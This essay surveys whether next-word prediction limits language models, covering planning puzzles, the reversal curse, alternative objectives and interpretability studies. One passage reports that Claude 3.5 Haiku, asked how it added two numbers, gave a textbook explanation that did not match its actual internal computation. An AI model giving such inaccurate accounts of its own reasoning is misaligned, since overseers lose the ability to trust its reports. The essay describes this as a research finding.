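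One of the simplest changes was to choose the goal at random from anywhere along the path. In the example above, if the goal is 31, the first step is the goal itself. If the goal is 12, the model has to trace back one connection, and if the goal is 58, it has to trace back two. Learning each case helps the model learn the next, so it can learn the procedure gradually instead of all at once. The model can still use the shortcut for the later steps, but the shortcut no longer prevents it from learning the first one.

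Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle tests planning. In some experiments, he asked models to list the beginning and end of every path before answering. They learned to name a correct beginning but usually couldn't match it to its end, even though this only requires following the connections from one to the other. Only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. He concludes that the difficulty lies in reconstructing a path rather than choosing between paths.

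His successes were fragile. All the graphs were small, with at most five paths of 15 nodes, and every method did worse as the graphs grew. When he placed the goals randomly but otherwise kept conditions close to the original ones, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. Still, his successes refute the claim that a GPT-style model can't learn this task through next-word training. They also show that the same objective can succeed or fail depending on the examples it is applied to, so we can't use a proof about the objective's minimum to predict what a model will learn.

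### Remembering the map

Nagarajan, who co-wrote the original criticism, later studied a version of the puzzle that models learn well. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), all the examples come from one large graph. The model learns the graph's connections during training, much as a language model learns facts about the world, instead of being given them in the prompt.

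The models were trained on every connection separately, in both directions, but on complete routes for only some of the paths. They were then tested on choosing the right first step towards the end of a path whose complete route had not appeared in training. Transformers and Mamba models reached up to 100% accuracy on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. They succeeded even when the training on routes covered only the first step, which had been impossible to learn when the graph was in the prompt.

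This seems to be because of how the models stored the connections. A model represents each node by a list of numbers, and nodes on the same path ended up with similar lists. The model could therefore choose the possible first step most similar to the goal, without tracing the path back one connection at a time. This similarity appeared even in models that had memorised only separate connections and had never seen a route.

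Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain their finding. On very small graphs, gradient descent took about two steps to find a plain lookup table of connections, but about 100 to find the more useful arrangement. Their evidence comes only from artificial tasks, and they note that attempts to get language models to combine remembered facts without writing out the steps have had mixed results. But the finding weakens the argument that a model can't learn a distant dependency unless training rewards each step towards it.

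### Originality in open-ended tasks

Some tasks have many good answers but still require the writer to choose the ending first. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer needed it in mind to connect shoes with spies in the question.

In their simplest imitation of this, the model has to name two children of the same parent and then the parent. It could do this efficiently by choosing the parent before naming the children. With 10 parents who have 100 children each, it would then have to learn only 1,000 parent-child links. Under teacher forcing, however, the model sees both children when it predicts the parent, so it doesn't learn from that prediction to choose a parent in advance. It then has to learn which second child can follow each first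 child, which amounts to about 100,000 pairs.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that followed the rules, differed from one another and had not appeared in the training data. When they also trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma with the true prefix hidden, this share rose nearly fivefold on two of the four tasks. The models trained only on next-word prediction copied more of their training examples. Reversing the text solved the path-star task, but it wouldn't help with three of these tasks because no writing order makes them easy.

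They describe the problem as inefficient use of data, because models trained on next-word prediction do learn these tasks to some extent. They expect the gap to shrink with more examples.

### Does this happen in ordinary text?

Nobody has yet shown that next-word training fails as completely on ordinary writing as it does on the path-star task. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether it does, and they didn't test very large models. They suggest that such a failure could affect fiction. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to have been a double agent who failed on purpose. A model can easily predict Bob's explanation when the betrayal is already in the text, so it may never learn that the author planned the explanation before writing the betrayal. It would then write arbitrary twists and add explanations afterwards.

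Stories should be easier to learn from than the path-star task. A partial solution to the puzzle earns no reward, but a partial solution to a story usually does, since even a vague suspicion of the gardener helps to predict earlier words. Ordinary text also contains many short, easy versions of most problems along with the hard ones, which is roughly what Frydenlund had to add to make the puzzle learnable. He expects the failure to matter little for complex tasks, but he didn't test ordinary text either.

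Nagarajan and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, a small experiment on news summaries. They compared ordinary training with hidden-prefix training and measured how varied the summaries were at the same level of quality. Hiding the prefix made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied on one of the two collections of articles. On the other, the difference wasn't always noticeable, and the smaller models showed no gain. However, a summary has to stay close to its article, so this task leaves little room for originality.

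Arithmetic gives clearer evidence of a milder problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small Transformer to add three-digit numbers. It learned from fewer examples when the true prefix was hidden, and from fewer still when it wrote the last digit of the sum first. People also start with the last digit when they add on paper, because each column may carry a one into the next. Printed sums run in the opposite order and omit the carrying, so a model trained on them has to work out the carries before it writes the first digit.

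## What do other ways of modelling whole texts gain or lose?

A model learns addition more easily if it writes the last digit of the answer first, although the reversed digits carry the same information. Similarly, a model of whole texts can predict the words in any order, because the chain rule gives p(text) for every order. Other orders may be easier or harder for a network to learn than left to right.

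### One text in two orders

In the three-text language, "the cat sat" has probability 0.4, "the cat ran" 0.1 and "the dog ran" 0.5. Every text has three words, so a predictor could just as well start with the last one. These are the correct probabilities for "the cat ran" in two orders:

| Order | First prediction | Second prediction | Third prediction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | "the": 1 | "cat": 0.5 | "ran": 0.2 | 0.1 |
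| Right to left | "ran": 0.6 | "cat": 1/6 | "the": 1 | 0.1 |

The losses are 0, 1 and 2.32 bits from left to right, and 0.74, 2.58 and 0 bits from right to left. Both add up to 3.32 bits. Three words can be predicted in six orders and ten words in 3,628,800, and an exact predictor has the same total loss on a given text whichever order it uses.

Real predictors do slightly better forwards than backwards, as Shannon's guesser did. In 2024, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler found that language models had a slightly higher loss when predicting the previous token instead of the next one, consistently across languages and model sizes. The entropy is the same in both directions, so the gap must come from what the networks can compute or learn.

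Du, Mei and Eisner (2023), in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, explain that a valid factorisation can still be a poor choice for learning, because the next-word probabilities may take too many parameters to express or too much data to learn. People choose words to achieve something, so a text may be most simply described by its goal. A next-word model has to compute how each possible word serves that goal, or store the results of such planning in its parameters.

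### The reversal curse

Word order matters even for single facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts about fictitious people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts that put the description first, each in 30 wordings. The model then gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training facts put the name first, the model never produced the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

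Berglund and colleagues saw a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about individuals. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

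The model's probabilities may contain the missing answer. Suppose 30 names are equally likely to start a sentence, and the model gives "is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" a probability of 0.9 after the right name and 0.001 after each of the others. Given that ending, the right name has probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 29 × 0.001) = 0.97. To calculate this, a program has to run the model once for each name and add up the results. When the model is asked the question, it runs only once before it starts to answer, and predicting the original sentences never required it to learn this sum.

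The reversal curse is consistent with the chain rule. "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?" is a different text from the training sentence, and if it never occurs in the training distribution, the loss doesn't constrain what the model predicts after it. However, people often state the same fact in both orders, so an exact model of human writing would make the reversed sentence more likely too. Berglund and colleagues therefore treat the curse as a failure to generalise. The models can still deduce the reversed fact when the original appears in the prompt.

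*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) partly attributes the problem to the training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-word prediction but trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed and names left intact. For the same amount of computation, their models did far better than ordinary ones on reversed questions. They argue that more text alone won't remove the problem, because most facts are rare however much text developers collect.

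Another remedy is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to recover them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two versions. In masked language modelling, the network uses the words on both sides of each gap. In masked fine-tuning, an ordinary left-to-right model is given the sentence with gaps and then predicts the complete sentence. The training data contained many facts in both orders, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one order. Ordinary next-word training scored close to 0%.

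| Test | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | First name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The tests on nonsense words and celebrities used a different pretrained model for each method, so those rows don't show which method is better. The last column is more informative. If training never hid the name that came first in a fact, the model never learned to produce that name from the rest of the sentence.

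Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' internal values for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear classifier found no distinctive step from one to the other. They conclude that the networks store two separate entries. A linear test could miss a more complicated connection, but the result suggests that masking works by giving the network practice at the backward question rather than by teaching it one fact that it can use in both directions.

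### Masked diffusion

Masked diffusion language models generate whole texts by filling gaps. For each training text, the program picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network predicts every hidden token from the visible ones. The program then divides the total log loss on the hidden tokens by t, which gives more weight to texts with few gaps.

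With this weighting, the expected loss equals the total loss from revealing the tokens one at a time, averaged over every possible order. This average is an upper bound on the log loss of the whole text. Suppose there are only two possible orders, and a network's predictions for "the cat sat" multiply to 0.4 in one and 0.1 in the other. The average loss is (1.32 + 3.32)/2 = 2.32 bits. A program that picks one of the orders at random produces the text with probability 0.25, a loss of 2 bits. The two losses are equal when every order gives the same probability. An exact predictor meets this condition, so masked diffusion and next-word prediction have the same ideal p(text).

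A masked model has more to learn than a left-to-right model. For a text of ten tokens, a left-to-right model makes ten predictions. A masked model may have to predict any of the ten from any selection of the other nine, which gives 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 different predictions.

To write, the program starts with a row of gaps and fills some of them at each step. It can fill several at once, which saves time but introduces errors even if every prediction is exact. After "the", the second word is "cat" or "dog" with probability 0.5 each, and the third is "sat" with probability 0.4 or "ran" with 0.6. Filling both gaps in one step gives:

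| Text | True probability | Both gaps filled at once |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| the cat ran | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| the dog ran | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| the dog sat | 0 | 0.2 |

A fifth of the time, the program now produces a text that should be impossible, because it chose each word independently of the other. Filling one gap at a time removes the error but takes more steps. Filling several at once is safe only when the hidden words hardly depend on each other, given the visible ones.

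Controlled comparisons suggest that the better method depends on whether text or computation is scarce. In 2024, Nie and colleagues estimated that masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much computation as left-to-right training to reach the same loss. That figure somewhat overstates the gap, because the loss measured for diffusion is only an upper bound. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues trained both kinds of model repeatedly on a limited collection of text. Left-to-right models were ahead at first, but they stopped improving sooner, and with enough passes the diffusion models reached a lower loss. Random masking gives a model different words to predict on each pass, so it can keep learning from the same text for longer.

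### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction keeps the usual writing order but trains the network to predict several tokens at each position. The network predicts the next token, and extra layers use the same internal values to predict later ones, up to K tokens ahead. Training lowers the sum of all these log losses. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a design in which developers discard the extra layers after training, leaving an ordinary next-word model with an ordinary p(text). If the network is large enough, the extra losses don't change its best next-word probabilities.

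Training a model to predict further ahead can change its internal representations. Zhong and colleagues trained small Transformers to find routes through random graphs of 100 nodes, then compared the models' internal values at points where the next step differed but the step after it was the same. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.03 higher than for random pairs with ordinary training, and 0.21 higher when the model also predicted two steps ahead. The greater similarity may help a model recognise that different routes lead to the same place.

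But the network can merge things it should keep apart. In a minimal example, the training data contained only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, predicting two steps ahead also strengthened the connection from A to D, which never appeared in the data. Zhong and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the extra layers' predictions towards the internal states the network reaches when it reads the later tokens.

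### Writing part of the future first

Another approach is to change the training texts and leave the network as it is. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copy a later passage to an earlier point in the text and put it between two special markers. In a children's story, the inserted passage might specify what the third sentence from that point should be. They train the model on an equal mixture of original and altered texts with the usual log loss, but don't train it to predict the opening marker.

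The altered text is another factorisation of the original, written so that a left-to-right model can learn it. The model first predicts a later passage from the opening, then predicts the rest from both. When it reaches that passage again in its original place, the words are easy to predict because it has already seen them.

On the path-star task with 20 paths of five nodes, training on the altered texts raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 5%, the level of guessing, to 100%. The model didn't need to write part of the path in advance, so what it learned from the altered texts carried over to ordinary writing. With two paths of ten nodes, it still guessed when it answered directly, but it reached 91% when it wrote an intermediate goal first. A 3-billion-parameter model trained in the same way solved this version directly. The larger model also solved two of the smaller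 puzzles when trained without any inserted passages, so some failures of next-word training on this task disappear in larger pretrained models.

In tests of an algorithm for finding connected groups in a graph, accuracy on the largest graphs rose from 27% to 48%, and to 51% when the model wrote its own goal first. The inserted passages made stories easier to control, but they didn't improve the model's storytelling. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new model's stories won 76.5% of comparisons when the researchers gave that model a goal and gave the ordinary model examples in its prompt, but only 40% when neither model had a goal.

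### Computing ahead before each word

The next word can also depend on words that the model has not yet written. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku in which the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3. A later cell can only hold 3, so the first must be 1. A person or a masked diffusion model can fill in the later cell first, but a left-to-right model has to work out the later cell before it writes the earlier one.

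At chosen points, latent lookahead has the network feed its internal values back in as input a fixed number of times before it picks a word. Each of these internal steps is trained to predict one of the coming tokens, and its loss is added to the ordinary next-word loss. Each step can use the values from all the others, so information about a later token can correct the prediction of the next one. The internal values depend only on the text so far, so the next-word probabilities still multiply to a valid p(text).

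Noci and colleagues trained two-layer Transformers from scratch and measured the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Next-word training | With blank extra tokens | With latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| Finding a connection in a graph | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The blank tokens let the network do extra computation without specifying what it is for. They didn't help at all on the 9×9 puzzles, so predicting upcoming tokens matters there. Depth doesn't explain the gain either, since an ordinary 32-layer network solved only 80% of the 4×4 puzzles. But the method is slow, because the internal steps have to run one after another, and the 9×9 puzzles used 70 of them.

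The advantage nearly disappeared in pretrained language models. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters solved about 11% of Sudokus with or without lookahead, and its score on school mathematics problems rose only from 46.3% to 47.0%. Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead, or that the skill may be hard to add after pretraining. Each setting had only one training run, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

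Du and colleagues tried a more literal form of lookahead. Their model samples several continuations from an ordinary language model and takes them as input before it predicts the next word. On logical formulas, a version with one extra layer to process the continuations had a loss of 0.476 per token, the same as an ordinary five-layer model and lower than the 0.486 of a four-layer one. But on some other tasks, the model seemed to benefit from the extra computation without using what the continuations contained.

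### Scoring finished texts

An energy-based model gives each complete text a single score, as in Blondel and colleagues' conversion. The text's energy is the negative of this score, so lower energy means higher probability. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that next-word models are a special case in which the energy is the text's total log loss in nats.

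A program can use the same energies to answer questions in any direction. To find who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, it can fix the title and compare the sentence's energy with each name filled in. To find what Uriah Hawthorne composed, it can fix the name and compare titles. The model therefore doesn't need to learn a separate prediction for each direction. Adding energies also combines requirements. If one energy is low for good English and another is low for texts that mention an owl, their sum is low for texts that meet both requirements.

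Energy-based models score whole texts, and turning those scores into probabilities requires a sum over all possible texts. Training methods have to work around this sum, for example by teaching the model to tell real texts from artificial ones. Sampling usually starts with a complete candidate text and improves it over many steps. But Lin and colleagues proved that energy-based models can represent some distributions that compact next-word models can't.

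### Comparing the model's own passages with real ones

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, keep the next-word model and change how developers fine-tune it. In energy-based fine-tuning, the model reads the opening of a real text and writes several continuations, each only eight tokens long. A frozen copy of the original model turns each continuation into a list of numbers, or features, taken from its middle layers. Training lowers the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and those of real ones:

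loss = ‖average features of the model's text − average features of real text‖²

A continuation gets a higher reward if its features resemble those of the real text, and a lower one if they resemble those of the model's other attempts. This penalty stops the model from writing the same safe continuation every time.

In the simplest case, the continuation is one word and its features only record which word it is. If the true probabilities after "the cat" are 0.8 for "sat" and 0.2 for "ran", and the model gives each 0.5, the loss is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Like the KL divergence, the loss falls to zero only when the probabilities are right. For longer passages, this is guaranteed only if the average features differ for every pair of distributions. With a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10³² possible eight-token continuations, so a few thousand features aren't enough. Adding some ordinary log loss,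 as Jelassi and colleagues usually do, makes the true distribution the only minimum again.

They compared the method with ordinary next-word fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing tests. These are the best results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on programming questions:

| Fine-tuning | Problems solved | Log loss on unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 0.338 |
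| Next-word prediction | 48.3% | 0.289 |
| Energy-based | 54.8% | 0.207 |
| Reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 0.774 |

Energy-based fine-tuning produced a lower log loss than training on log loss directly. It reached about 0.25 even without log loss added to its training objective. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that ordinary training doesn't correct how a model's remaining errors affect the text it writes.

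The results on raw code, which came without tests, show that models with almost the same average loss can differ in how many problems they solve. Energy-based fine-tuning had a log loss of 0.499 and solved 52.4% of problems in a single sampled attempt, while next-word training had a log loss of 0.501 and solved 46.7%.

In the comparison, each method made two passes over the data, but energy-based updates take longer because the model must first generate continuations. Jelassi and colleagues used the method only for fine-tuning, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found that features from a network with random weights worked only modestly worse, so much of the gain may not depend on the features capturing meaning.

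### A different target or an easier path?

Multi-token prediction, latent lookahead and masked diffusion could not improve a predictor that already gave every next word its exact probability, because the exact distribution already minimises their losses. The same is true of energy-based fine-tuning with some log loss added. These methods make the same p(text) easier to learn, through more varied training tasks, more computation per word or training on the model's own writing. Their gains are evidence that ordinary next-word training is an inefficient way to learn p(text), not that p(text) is the wrong target.

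Reversing texts or inserting goals into them changes the training target slightly, because the model learns to predict texts that people didn't write in that form. But an exact model of the original texts already determines how likely each name is before a given ending, or how a story is likely to continue if its last sentence is fixed. Training on the altered texts lets the model give these probabilities as ordinary next-word predictions, without long sums.

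Models can also be trained to write programs that pass tests, rather than to match the distribution of real text. This raised the share of problems solved from 48.4% to 53.5% but more than doubled the log loss, because a program that passes the tests earns the full reward however unlike human code it is. Energy-based fine-tuning, which still aims to match the distribution of real text, solved slightly more problems. At least for small models on these tasks, a better method of matching real text helped as much as rewarding programs for passing tests.

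## Is prediction only a pretext for learning an algorithm?

In the version of multi-token prediction that Zhong and colleagues analysed, developers discard the extra layers after training, so those layers' predictions serve only to shape the rest of the network. Some people see next-word prediction itself the same way. They think the task is useful because of what a network has to learn to do it well, and that a language model's behaviour depends on the algorithm it has learned rather than on the objective that produced it.

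### Learning from jigsaw puzzles

A pretext task is a training task that developers choose because of what a system must learn in order to solve it. The idea became popular in computer vision, where labelling photographs by hand is expensive. Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, trained a network on puzzles made from 1.3 million unlabelled photographs. For each puzzle, a program cut part of a photograph into nine tiles and shuffled them into one of 1,000 arrangements. The network had to identify the arrangement. Because the program had produced the arrangement, no human had to supply the answer.

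Noroozi and Favaro wanted the network's features, the internal values it computes from an image, rather than the solved puzzles. They reused these features to classify and locate objects. A network that can tell where a tile with a dog's ear belongs has probably learned something about dogs. They report that their features worked better on several standard tests than those from earlier methods that also trained without labels.

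But a network can also solve a jigsaw by matching colours or by following a line from the edge of one tile to the next, which teaches it nothing about dogs. Noroozi and Favaro call such solutions "shortcuts", and much of their method is meant to block them. They left random gaps between the tiles, 11 pixels wide on average, and altered the colours. They also shuffled each photograph in about 69 different ways, because a network that always saw the same tile in the same place could memorise its position. So the score on a pretext task doesn't show whether the network has learned anything useful, as the shortcut in the path-star task also demonstrated.

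Language models differ from the jigsaw solver because developers use their predictions after training. A base model writes by sampling from the same next-word probabilities that training adjusted, so prediction can't be only a pretext in its case. The pretext view is more plausible as a claim about explanation. On that reading, we need to know how a model arrives at its predictions to know what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

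Suppose the training texts contain every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. One network stores all 10,000 answers, and another adds the digits and carries. Both give every correct answer a probability of 1, so both have a log loss of zero on the answers. Given 123 + 456, the first network has no stored answer, while the second can still calculate 579. The training objective can't explain this difference, because it was the same for both networks.

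Defenders of the pretext view expect training to favour something like the adding network, because real text contains far more problems than any network could store answers to. They expect training to find the algorithm that a rational solver with the same limited resources would use.

### Alexander's levels of optimisation

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related argument in his 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He doesn't call prediction a pretext. He argues that people who dismiss AI systems as "just" next-token predictors confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. He describes several levels, each with a human counterpart:

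| Level | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimisation | Evolution selects for survival and reproduction | Companies design systems for profit |
| Learning | The brain predicts what the senses will report next | Training improves the prediction of the next token |
| What learning produces | A model of the world and ways of thinking | A model of the world and ways of thinking |
| Low-level machinery | Strange patterns of activity in neurons | Strange patterns of internal values |

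Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction. Alexander also mentions a monk who swears an oath of celibacy, even though his brain evolved to promote reproduction. Similarly, a network trained to predict tokens needn't work out an answer by considering which tokens often appear together.

Alexander admits that the comparison with evolution is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the AI companies rather than to next-token prediction. The closer human counterpart to next-token prediction is predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. In his deliberately simplified example, a child learns that three plus three is six partly by predicting the teacher's next word.

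The main point doesn't depend on predictive coding, which is still debated as a general theory of the brain, because evolution alone shows that a selection process can produce something that doesn't resemble the criterion for selection. Alexander concludes that none of these levels supports a contrast between humans who really think and machines that only predict. He accepts that humans and machines may use different algorithms and that some differences may be important.

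His argument supports the claim that the objective doesn't describe the mechanism. It doesn't follow that the objective selects a good mechanism, which the sufficiency argument also requires. The network that stores 10,000 sums doesn't work by estimating which token is likely either, but it is bad at arithmetic.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

If different mechanisms can give equally good predictions, two models with the same loss may differ in how useful they are for later tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested this with networks that filled in masked words. They generated the training text artificially, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train networks almost to that level. They then measured how well the networks' internal values could be used for other tasks, such as identifying the hidden grammatical symbols used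 to generate a sentence.

Networks with practically the same loss performed differently on later tasks. Larger networks did better than smaller ones, and a network's results kept improving after its loss had stopped falling. Networks trained with an added objective designed to harm their later performance did worse despite having the same loss. Liu and colleagues also found that the internal values of real networks were more useful for these tasks than a table of exactly correct word probabilities.

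Liu and colleagues explain the differences by the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the loss rises when the network's parameters change slightly. They prove, for a simplified setting, that ordinary gradient descent tends towards flat solutions among those with the lowest loss. In their experiments, the flatter networks also did better on the later tasks. Since all these solutions have the same loss, the preference for flat ones comes from the training method rather than the objective.

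Two next-word models that gave identical probabilities after every possible opening would write the same texts equally often, even if they worked differently inside. The differences that Liu and colleagues measured matter when someone trains a model further or reuses its internal values, as developers do in post-training. Their networks also came close to the minimum possible loss on simplified data, which no language model has done on real text.

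With real text, loss is usually a good guide to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when their size and design differ. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained in different ways, and found that loss alone predicted their results on other tests. But for difficult tests, including mathematics and programming, it measured log loss on the correct answers rather than the number of problems solved, because small models rarely get any right. It is less surprising that loss predicts another log loss than it would be if loss predicted how many problems a model solves.

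When models have similar losses, the one with the lower loss isn't always better at other tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied a training setting that keeps a network's parameters small. The value that gave the lowest loss in the first stage of training didn't always give the best results on later tasks. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a network with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers after the same 250 billion tokens, yet did slightly worse on other tests. These gaps are small compared with the improvement from a large fall in loss, but they show that the loss doesn't measure everything about how a network works.

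### An Othello board inside a network

Researchers can look for that missing information in a network's internal values. A well-known early study used the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small Transformer to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. They did not give it the rules or show it a board. After it had trained on about 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions.

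To find out how it did this, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that guess what is on each square from the network's internal values. The probes were right more than 98% of the time. This shows that the values contain the information, but the network might not have used it, or the probe might have computed much of it itself.

They therefore changed the internal values partway through the calculation until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour on one square. If the network used this record of the board, its predictions should now fit the altered position. The change reduced the average difference between the predicted moves and the legal moves on the altered board from 2.68 moves to 0.12. The intervention also worked for positions that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have been recalling games from its training data.

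Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. This suits the task because the same rule then applies to both players. With this description, a much simpler probe could read the board from the network's internal values, and simple arithmetic on those values could change the board the network represents.

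Even so, the network may work out the board less neatly than a person would. The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* found that the network combines many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. A system can therefore track its situation accurately without learning one compact procedure for doing so.

### Keeping track of what remains uncertain

A reader of ordinary text, unlike an Othello player, rarely has enough information to be sure of the situation. In the detective story example, the word "muddy" had a probability of 0.22, of which 0.15 came from the case where the gardener was guilty. If the next word is "muddy", his probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.15/0.22, or about 0.68. A belief state is a full set of such probabilities for the hidden facts that affect the rest of the text. Once a predictor has the right belief state, it can discard the words that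 led to it.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small Transformers. They trained the networks on sequences from processes whose hidden states they knew, so they could calculate the correct belief state after every token. For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear function of the network's internal values could reproduce this fractal.

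In another process, some belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The network represented these states differently too, although it was trained only to predict the next token. This fits the proof that correct prediction depends on later text. However, the main evidence is a correlation and, unlike the Othello experiments, doesn't show that changing the recorded belief changes the predictions as it should.

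### Rhymes, line breaks and addition in Claude

Anthropic has found structured calculations in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended "grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second.

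When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green" but did not rhyme. The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, so the planned ending affected the words before it. This is much stronger evidence of planning than the rhyme alone.

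A later Anthropic study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), examined how a model predicts line breaks. Suppose a text has lines of up to 40 characters, the current line has 36, and the next word is "castle". With a space before it, the word needs 7 characters and only 4 are left, so the right prediction is a line break. The model receives tokens of different lengths and no character count, so it has to compute both the line width and its position in the current line.

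The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters as a position on a curve in about six dimensions. It compares this curve with a similar one for line width by, in effect, rotating one against the other. By intervening on these values, the researchers confirmed that the model uses them to predict line breaks. They also found that inserting certain symbols could disrupt the count. Alexander uses this study as his main example because a line break is a token, so the model is predicting the next token, but its method is nothing like looking up which token usually comes next.

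A model may also use methods that people wouldn't expect. In Lindsey and colleagues' study, the model added 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimated the sum, and another determined that its last digit was 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model produced the textbook explanation of carrying the one. That explanation was itself predicted text, and it didn't match the calculation.

These experiments support the claim that the objective doesn't describe the mechanism, but they are weaker evidence about how good the mechanism is in general. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so some of its planning may come from that.

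### Accurate predictions from a broken map

Other researchers looked for coherent world models in accurate predictors and didn't find them. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. They found no coherent map of the streets in the networks, even though almost all the turns the networks predicted were legal.

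Vafa and colleagues tested this by comparing routes. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same directions are valid after both, so a predictor with a coherent map should accept the same continuations. If two routes lead to different corners, it should identify the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. The networks often failed both tests. When the researchers drew the map that best fitted a network's directions, it included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets.

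The faults hardly mattered on ordinary trips. But when the researchers forced occasional detours, the networks made many more mistakes. In one case, a detour rate of only 1% cut accuracy from nearly 100% to about 67%. A driver with a real map would find another way from the new corner. A network trained on random wandering handled detours far better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because it had seen many more ways to reach each corner.

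The same tests help explain the Othello results. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games had a coherent model of the board, while one trained on games between strong players did not. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games don't show much of the board's behaviour. Whether a network learns a good mechanism therefore depends on the variety of its training data as well as the objective.

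In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a Transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force between each planet and its sun, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they found was nonsensical, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

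The network's original task didn't require Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler described the shape and timing of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who can continue an ellipse can predict a planet's next position. Newton's law matters when the same principle has to apply to something new, such as a falling apple or a spacecraft. The experiment shows that a predictor can perform almost perfectly on its training task without learning the most general explanation of its data.

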